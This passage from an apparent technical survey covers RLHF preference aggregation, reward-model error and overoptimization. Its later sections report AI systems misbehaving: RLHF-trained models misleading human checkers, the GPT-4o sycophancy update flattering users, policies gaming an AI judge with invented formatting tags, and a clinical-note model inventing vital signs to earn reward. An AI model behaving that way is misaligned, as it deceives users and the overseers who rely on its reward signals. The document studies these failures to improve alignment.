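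They then sorted samples of divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, raters disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting, ambiguous prompts and taste were also common. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

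Reward models can hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's five-point scores, with the raters' labels combined. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when each answer had a rater who strongly preferred it. A policy trained on such scores learns to favor one answer almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed.

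Disagreement alone doesn't contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which fails only when the splits on different pairs don't fit together.

### How badly one score per answer fits

The largest test concerns whole models rather than single answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site gives each of 129 models one Bradley-Terry score. The paper found that votes between related models were more lopsided than these scores imply. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times for other pairs from the same lab. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%.

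Bakshi and colleagues think this happens because near-copies differ in only a few details, so the vote depends on those details instead of on general taste. A newer set of 136,000 votes showed the same pattern, though less precisely. Two answers sampled from one policy are also near-copies, so reward models may have the same problem, but they present this only as a hypothesis.

This misfit involves no cycles, because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number never changes which model is the favourite. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order. More flexible statistical models that can represent cycles were almost no better at predicting new votes.

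Reward models for single answers show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of preference model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%, a general model that can represent cycles scored 70.08%, and a hybrid of the two scored 70.95%. Versions of the hybrid with a component removed scored between 69.98% and 71.25%, so its lead of 0.85 points is weak evidence that the hybrid is better. The benchmark also can't show how common cycles are, because a single score for each answer is enough to pick the best one. Huang and colleagues tested cycles directly only on preferences they had constructed to be cyclic.

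Models that allow cycles can predict outcomes clearly better than Bradley-Terry when those outcomes contain cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) reports that one such model correctly predicted 76.6% of matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. On tennis matches, Bradley-Terry did slightly better. On this evidence, preferences between chatbot answers seem more like tennis results than StarCraft results.

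### Inconsistent raters and inconsistent majorities

A majority cycle can arise in two ways. Individual raters may contradict themselves, as the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969. Or each rater may have a consistent ranking while the group's majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier two-to-one example.

AI judges also contradict themselves. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable judgements and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Part of the inconsistency came from models favouring whichever answer appeared in a certain position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that inconsistency may also arise when a model switches between several rankings that are each consistent. If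 so, a single AI judge can produce cycles in the same way as a group of people with different rankings.

The preference matrix sometimes shows that a cycle can't come from disagreement between consistent raters alone. A rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so across a group of consistent raters the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The two-to-one cycle reaches this limit exactly. The 80–20 cycle used earlier to study repeated rounds adds up to 2.4, which requires at least 40% of raters to hold cyclic preferences themselves. Random slips of the Bradley-Terry kind don't raise the limit, because a mix of consistent rankings could produce the same probabilities.

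Weaker cycles are hard to rule out. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests assume there is no cycle and look for evidence of one, so finding none may only mean that there is too little data. Toyoda's test instead assumes a cycle (or a borderline case) and looks for evidence against it. If the observed shares matched the five raters' preferences exactly, the test would need about 105 labels per pair to confirm at the 5% level that their majorities are consistent, while MultiPref has four per pair.

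*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in one model of random rankings with at least three raters, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This does not rule out a Condorcet winner, since the cycle may involve only poor answers that the winner beats.

What training should aim at depends on whether a cycle comes from disagreement among raters or from individual raters' own preferences. If every rater has a consistent ranking, we can ask which policy serves them best on average, but there may be no scores to average if the raters' own preferences are cyclic.

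### The strength of a preference

Even consistent raters don't show how much they care when they pick a winner. Suppose each of the five raters values each answer between 0 and 1. The table gives two sets of values that fit the same rankings.

| | Three raters who rank B first | Two raters who rank A first | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy compromise | B 1, A 0.9, C 0 | A 1, C 0.5, B 0 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
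| Costly compromise | B 1, A 0.1, C 0 | A 1, C 0.9, B 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

If raters always choose the answer they value more, both cases produce the same preference matrix. RLHF without a KL penalty therefore converges to A in both. A is the best answer for the easy compromise, but it gives only half the best achievable average value in the other case. The Nash equilibrium is B in both cases, which gives only 64% of the best average value for the easy compromise but is the best answer in the other case. Neither more data nor faster convergence would let either method distinguish the cases.

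If raters choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, their choices can show how strong those preferences are. Suppose raters choose by the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own values, and pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. In the easy case, the three raters who slightly prefer B to A then choose B only 61% of the time, so A beats B in 63% of all comparisons. In the costly case, B beats A in 70%. RLHF and Nash learning would now both choose A in the easy case and B in the costly one.

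Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 result. Asking the same raters again could distinguish the two cases if they answer afresh each time, because indifferent raters would often switch answers and raters with strong preferences rarely would.

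Developers often discard still more information by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda ranking with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. If all five raters voted on every pair, B would win two contests and A one, so RLHF would now favour B. This step can therefore change the target as much as switching from RLHF to Nash learning.

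### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much damage this missing information causes. The value a rater places on an answer is its *utility*, a number between 0 and 1. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy. It is calculated for the population that makes this ratio largest, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of what was possible.

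Each rater is assumed to prefer answer x to answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that rater's utility. β measures how reliably raters pick the answer they value more and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6 as an illustration, which gives the 99% choice probabilities in the previous example.

The distortion arises because the logistic function flattens as the utility gap grows. At β = 4.6, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance of a win from 50% to 61%, while a gap of 1 raises it to 99%. A preference ten times as strong raises the chance of a win only about four times as much, so many mild preferences can outweigh a few strong ones even when the strong ones add up to more utility.

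In a worst case, 2.3% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Comparisons then split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so the data can't identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other answer. A method can only guess, and with many answers to choose from, it will almost always miss the one that is 2.34 times as good. This ratio doesn't reflect the absolute loss, which is tiny because hardly anyone cares much about any of the answers.

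For general β, the same construction shows that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

if each rater makes one comparison. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. The proof uses two straight lines to bound the logistic curve. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, which is the curve's average slope between 0 and β. Its steepest slope, at zero, is ¼. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

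σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side, averaged over raters and answers, is at least zero. The right side must be too, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. Since 1/(4ℓ) = D, its distortion is at most D.

The proof for RLHF is longer because RLHF picks the answer with the best win rate against the sampled answers. The proof has to compare both this answer and the best answer with the sample, so it uses the straight-line bounds twice, which gives a bound of D². As the table shows, a limit on KL divergence makes the difference between the methods much larger. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can take any form.

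| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, β = 4.6 | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | 2.34 |
| No KL limit, large β | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | About β/2 |
| KL limit, answers drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with β | Same as without a limit |
| KL limit, any distribution of pairs | No finite bound | Same as without a limit |

### Why a KL limit can hurt RLHF

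Consider three answers, X, Y and Z, with β = 4.6. Suppose 96% of raters value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z is the best answer, but the reference policy almost never gives it, and the KL limit allows the policy to move freely only between X and Y. Of these two, X is better, with an average utility of 0.21 compared with 0.04 for Y, and it beats Y in 70% of comparisons.

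If 99% of the sampled answers are Z, though, the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. Y wins 4.9% of these comparisons, because a few raters strongly prefer it, and X wins 4.6%. RLHF therefore scores Y higher and moves the policy towards it, which loses about four fifths of the achievable utility. At β = 10, a smaller group of enthusiasts can make the loss more than 600-fold. Nash learning avoids this because it compares X and Y with each other within the KL limit.

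The example only works if most comparisons include an answer that the reference policy rarely gives. Developers often sample the compared answers from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. The exponential result is a reason to avoid comparing answers from a model very different from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF loses this much.

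### What "optimal" means for Nash learning

No method has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning under the same conditions, but Nash learning can still do worse than RLHF for a particular group. In the easy-compromise example, if β is above about 16, the three raters choose B reliably enough to give it a majority over A. Nash learning then selects B, with an average utility of 0.60, while RLHF under uniform sampling selects A, with 0.94.

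More reliable raters also weaken the guarantee, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. As β grows without limit, so does D. Gölz and colleagues prove that a method that rarely chooses an answer that loses every majority vote can't beat the bound, even if each rater makes two or more comparisons and the method uses how those choices relate. RLHF and Nash learning both meet this condition.

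With a KL penalty, the distortion guarantee compares a policy only with others that are no further from the reference than it is, as does the guarantee on win rates. A policy kept very close to a poor reference can therefore have low distortion and still serve raters badly.

The analysis also depends on assuming that all raters share the same β. A rater who clicks carelessly and one who has only a mild preference both split their choices almost evenly, so the analysis would treat carelessness as mild preference.

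### Using what is known about each user

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the result to services that can tailor their answers to what they know about a user, such as settings or past requests. Training a separate policy for each group doesn't work, because a user may belong to several groups but can receive only one policy. Training one for every combination of groups could require 2^K policies for K groups and leave little data for each.

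Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps a policy for every group. For each user, it combines the policies of the groups the user belongs to, then updates them after the user's single comparison. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its distortion is at most D in all the groups at once. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

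They also prove a much better bound for groups whose members mostly agree. Let the *shortfall* be the difference between the average utility if everyone received their favourite answer and the average under the best single policy. With unlimited data, the loss compared with that best policy is at most D − 1 times the shortfall. This bound also holds for ordinary Nash learning. In the easy-compromise example at β = 4.6, the shortfall is only 0.06, so the bound guarantees an average utility of at least 0.86, compared with 0.40 under the general bound.

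Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. Open-ended text has far more than four options, and the method needs groups that predict taste. If each of the five raters' groups were known, the model could answer B to three of them and A to the other two, giving everyone a utility of 1.

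### Giving each opinion its share

A model that can't tell users apart could still divide its answers in proportion to their first choices. For the five raters, it would answer A 40% of the time and B 60%. Voting theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*, because it amounts to drawing a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite answer. Nobody can gain by naming a false favourite, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of one that resists such manipulation.

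The preference matrix doesn't always contain enough information to apply this rule. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, the matrix is the same, but now A is nobody's favourite.

Kim and colleagues, in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore work with upper bounds on the share of raters who favour each answer. Raters whose favourite is answer i prefer it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed i's lowest win rate against another answer. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this lowest win rate. For the five raters, the lowest win rates are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, so the method recovers the exact shares.

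Kim and colleagues' method also does well on the earlier cycle. It gives A and C 40% each and B 20%, matching the raters' first choices, whereas the Nash equilibrium gave C 60% and A and B 20% each. But when raters split evenly on every pair of three answers, the method gives each answer a third, whatever the raters' true first choices are.

With M answers, no method based on the matrix can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its proper share. This is a serious limit for language models, where M is enormous. Rewording one answer can also change another's probability. Suppose the model could write B in ten ways that raters like equally well. Each version's lowest win rate would be 0.5, so A's probability would fall from 40% to 7%, although support for A hasn't changed. To prevent this, a developer would have to group equivalent answers before applying the method.

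Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won about 78% and 77% of comparisons with a random recommendation, but each gave some group's favourite no probability. The proportional method won only 60%, but every favourite received at least 49% of its proper share on average across runs. An adjustable version can move towards the Condorcet winner, but it becomes less proportional as it does. No method can be fully proportional and always choose the Condorcet winner, because a winner with 51% support would have to receive all the probability, leaving none for the options the other 49% prefer.

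The gains were smaller when Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was trained on simulated groups with different tastes in style. The worst-served group received 50% of its proper share, compared with 38% under DPO. For groups that differed in expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%.

### Average utility, majority rule or proportional shares

The five raters show what each standard gives up. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen rater receives their favourite answer.

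| Policy | Average utility, easy compromise | Average utility, costly compromise | Chance of favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.94 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.92 | 60% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 52% |

The proportional policy is never the best here, but it is the safest if the strength of preferences is unknown. Whatever values the raters place on the answers, each gets their favourite at least 40% of the time, so the average utility is at least 40% of the highest possible. Always answering A or always answering B can bring that share arbitrarily close to zero, for instance if the only raters who care strongly are those who value the chosen answer at zero. This is consistent with the optimality of Nash learning, which assumes that raters' hesitation reveals some of the strength of their preferences.

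Average utility is the most informative standard when we can measure it, because it counts both how many people care and how much. But it requires comparing one person's utility of 0.9 with another's, and it allows large losses for a few people in exchange for small gains for many. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Majority rule doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel, but it treats a 51% preference like a unanimous one.

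The best choice depends on what people disagree about. Answer length was the largest source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, and drawing a length at random would often give users the version they dislike. Remembering a user's preference, or asking, works better than any of the three policies in the table. But when raters disagree about safety, as they did in 16% of the divided pairs sampled from MultiPref, a proportional policy would comply with a dangerous request at a rate equal to the share of raters who want it to. Maximizing the raters' average utility could also go wrong, because the people harmed by an answer may not be among the raters.

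## When raters are wrong: how errors grow as the target is approached

People often choose an answer they would reject if they knew more about it. A rater may mistake a confident tone for competence, or length for thoroughness. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same mistakes and makes new ones on answers that raters rarely saw. Training a language model on the reward model's scores can then turn a small scoring error into the language model's main behaviour.

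### Careless errors and biased ones

Random errors do little harm. Suppose each of the five raters presses the wrong button in 20% of comparisons. A 60–40 majority then looks like 56–44, and the unanimous preference for A over C looks like 80–20. Every win rate moves towards one half by the same proportion, so A still has the highest Borda score under uniform sampling and B still wins both of its majority votes. A developer can make up for the lost signal by collecting more labels.

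When raters' errors lean in the same direction, more labels make the reward model fit those errors more closely instead of averaging them out. Raters' preference for long answers is one example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on a reward that depended only on length. These models gained most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF made over imitation training, although the AI judge that measured this may also have been biased toward long answers.

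Confidence also misleads raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) varied how assertively models wrote and found that raters noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

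OpenAI has described a failure of this kind in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Standard evaluations and trials with a small share of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

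Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute such failures to compressing many qualities into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward, and the fabricated argument is usually easier to write.

### How a wrong score changes the policy

Suppose the correct reward is r, but the developer trains on r + e, where the error e(y) is never larger than ε in either direction. The KL-regularized optimum reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/τ), so the error multiplies the odds between answers i and j by

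exp[(e(i) − e(j))/τ].

In the worst case, one answer is overrated by ε and the other is underrated by ε, which changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of exp(2ε/τ). For ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.2 at τ = 1, 7.4 at τ = 0.1 and about 485 million at τ = 0.01.

A large change in the odds need not cause a large loss. For any policy, the objective computed with the wrong reward differs from the true one by at most ε. The policy that maximizes the wrong objective therefore comes within 2ε of the best possible value of the true objective, whatever τ is, so a reward model that is nearly right about every answer is safe to maximize. With ε = 0.1, training might strongly favour one answer over another that is slightly better, but the loss is at most 0.2.

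Developers can't check every answer, though. They usually measure a reward model's accuracy on typical ones. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer one time in a thousand, and the reward model scores it 1 when it deserves 0 at most. All other answers correctly score 0. The target then gives the bad answer this often:

| τ | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 |
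| 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |

If a developer tested this reward model on 1,000 comparisons between answers from the reference policy, the bad answer would appear about twice on average, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The measured accuracy would look excellent in either case.

The policy at τ = 0.1 has a KL divergence of only 6.4 from the reference, and real training often moves the policy much further. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small model with nine methods, none of which used an explicit KL penalty. The methods reached their best held-out reward at divergences between 27 and 45. A divergence of 27 is enough for a model to always give an answer that the reference policy would give once in 500 billion attempts.

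### Errors that ordinary labels miss

One remedy is to have experts label some answers and correct the reward before training on it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show why the choice of answers matters. They bound the loss from a wrong reward by

(1/2τ) × coverage × variance of the remaining error.

The variance is calculated over the answers the experts labelled. Coverage is the largest factor by which training could make an answer more common than it was among those answers. In the worked case at τ = 0.1, if the labelled answers come from the reference policy, the variance can be as small as 0.001. But training makes the bad answer 957 times as common, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

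Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which draws answers from a model optimized against the flawed reward and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. They analyse a case where K bad answers share a small total probability δ, and each label corrects the reward for only the answer it belongs to. Making the reward safe takes on the order of (K/δ) log K labels when answers are drawn from the reference policy, and about K log K with envelope sampling. No sampling method can do substantially better than envelope sampling.

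Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on flattery. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same kind of model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, and the target policy for this judge at τ = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. After 256 labels drawn from the original model, the error was still above 33% because nearly all the labels fell on correct answers. With 256 envelope samples, it dropped to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the target policies exactly, so these policies' error rates don't depend on how well training works.

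A second experiment involved actual training of a 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge rewarded complete documentation, but it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the original model, DPO training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The reference labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians, so the experiment tests agreement with a stronger model.

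### Why quality can rise and then fall

*Overoptimization* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. It can occur even if the reward model is right about most answers. Suppose the reference policy gives ordinary answers (true reward 0) 90% of the time, good answers (true reward 1) 9.9% of the time, and bad answers (true reward −1) 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the bad answers a 2.

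| τ | Ordinary | Good | Bad | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 31% | 59% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

At first the policy mostly moves from ordinary answers to good ones, because good answers are 99 times as common as bad ones. But eventually the bad answers' higher score outweighs their rarity. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady progress from the first row to the last.

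Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then fell. When they picked the highest-scoring of n samples instead, the gold reward followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are constants. On this curve, a policy with four times the divergence of the peak is no better than the reference.

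Direct methods have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared three of them, including DPO and IPO, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Quality rose and then fell for all three, often before training had finished one pass through the dataset.

More data raises the peak slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models each answer's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain also can't exceed the expected quality of the best of 2M draws, which is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The achievable gain therefore grows like the smaller of √K and √(log M). Once K exceeds roughly log M, increasing it further can't raise the achievable gain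 without more data.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, the experiment is better evidence that peak reward grows slowly with M than that it follows the exact formula. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by only 40%.

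Replacing the reward model with written grading criteria (rubrics) doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model to satisfy rubrics for medical answers and tested it on a different set of medical questions. The test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the test score fell by 22 points from its peak.

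Quality doesn't always rise first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning earned a proxy reward for citations and legal phrasing. The true reward stayed near zero throughout training, averaging 0.03 over the second half, when the proxy reward averaged 1.02. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose a superficial proxy on purpose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization makes common.

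### When a KL penalty helps

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties under a weak reward and a reliable one, using two small Qwen models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the weak reward, another small model compared each answer with the correct solution and scored it from 1 to 5. For the reliable reward, a program checked the answer and its format. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

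| Reward | Penalty | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| AI judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI judge | KL | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI judge | Gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Program | KL | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Program | Gradient | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the judge's scores almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues observed models fooling the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Adding the penalty prevented this. But when the program supplied the reward, the smaller model scored 8 points lower with the same kind of penalty than without it, because the penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones.

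For the same reason, a KL penalty does little about biases that are already common in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer and a frank one equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the flattering one. The penalty favors neither answer, and at τ = 0.1, RLHF's target policy gives the flattering one 98% of the time.

### When extreme errors defeat the penalty

The effect of the penalty also depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions under the reference policy. If quality has variance σ², the KL-regularized target raises average quality by σ²/τ, exactly as it would without the error, so average quality never falls as the penalty weakens. But the error moves the policy further from the reference. If quality and error have equal variance,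 the gain at a given divergence is 71% of what an accurate reward would achieve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error is independent of quality and both are *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. The result is very different for a *heavy-tailed* error X, for which

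e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x² for x above 1. A policy could copy the reference policy in all but one case out of 100,000, and in that case give an answer with an error above one million. This raises the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 200. Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed reward allows policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. The true quality of these policies may be no better than the reference policy's.

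The formula for the KL-regularized optimum fails here as well. It divides by Z, the average of exp(reward/τ) under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every τ. No optimal policy exists, and a stronger penalty doesn't create one. The same average appears when Wang, Liu and Blanchet bound a reward model's average error on a policy's answers. For any λ > 0, it is at most

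[KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E(exp(λ|e|))]/λ,

where E is an average over the reference policy's answers. When the errors have light tails, limiting the divergence therefore limits the average error. When they have heavy tails, the second term is infinite and the bound is empty.

A language model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed, but they could still behave that way over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that looked roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

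These results suggest that catastrophic failure through heavy tails is unlikely for reward models of this kind, but they don't show that the KL penalty is sufficient. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they acknowledge that this probably isn't true in practice. In the example with good and bad answers, the policy was almost entirely bad at τ = 0.1, even though the scores never exceeded 2.

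### Pessimistic and robust rewards

A developer can lower the scores of answers that the data barely cover, instead of keeping the policy near the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this by repeatedly looking for answers that a reward model might overrate. At each step, the reference model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a typical answer. A second term in the training objective keeps the scores consistent with the raters' comparisons, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

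They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model compared the results with summaries written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | Divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

The model trained only to imitate example summaries had a win rate of 25.6%, so maximizing the ordinary reward without a penalty made the summaries much worse than no preference training. With the pessimistic reward, the policy moved very far from the reference and still wrote good summaries, so distance from the reference is a poor measure of harm by itself. The practical gain is less clear, because the pessimistic reward's 40.8% is barely above the 40.2% that the ordinary reward achieved with a well-chosen penalty.

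Pessimism can also be excessive. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested a standard robust method, which maximizes the reward under the worst plausible scoring of the answers. Its highest held-out reward was 0.79, lower than that of two ordinary reinforcement learning methods (1.20 and 1.27) and two ways of combining several reward models (0.94 and 1.00). Their own method reached 1.43 by minimizing *regret*, the most that the policy could fall short of the best policy when the same plausible scoring is applied to both. A scoring that gives every policy a low reward barely affects regret, so this method is less pessimistic.

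These figures are each method's peak score from a held-out reward model, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Comparing peaks ignores the benefit of a method that mainly prevents the decline afterwards, so the results are weaker evidence against pessimism than they first appear.

The gradient penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments discourages policies where a small change in the model's weights would sharply change the reward, on the theory that false peaks in the reward tend to be narrow. They also tried replacing the KL penalty's reference with the current model at regular intervals. This raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarization model from 62.2% to 78.1%, although it made no difference for one of the four models they tested. If each interval reached its target, the result would be the same as using a smaller τ from the start. No smaller τ matched it, so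 the benefit must come from the path training took rather than from the target.

None of these methods corrects a bias that the raters share. If raters consistently prefer long answers, every reward function that fits their comparisons will too, so plausible reward functions won't disagree in a way that a pessimistic method could detect. A preference for length is also a broad trend rather than a narrow peak, and Ackermann and colleagues note that their penalty may favour rewards that are flat but wrong. Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the comparisons, such as expert checks or a test of whether the answer works.

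### Do Nash methods escape these errors?

The Nash equilibrium that Munos and colleagues proposed depends on win rates, which in practice come from a trained preference model. If each predicted win rate is wrong by at most ε, the equilibrium that training finds still wins at least ½ − ε of true comparisons against any policy. If the errors are at most 5 percentage points, it wins at least 45%.

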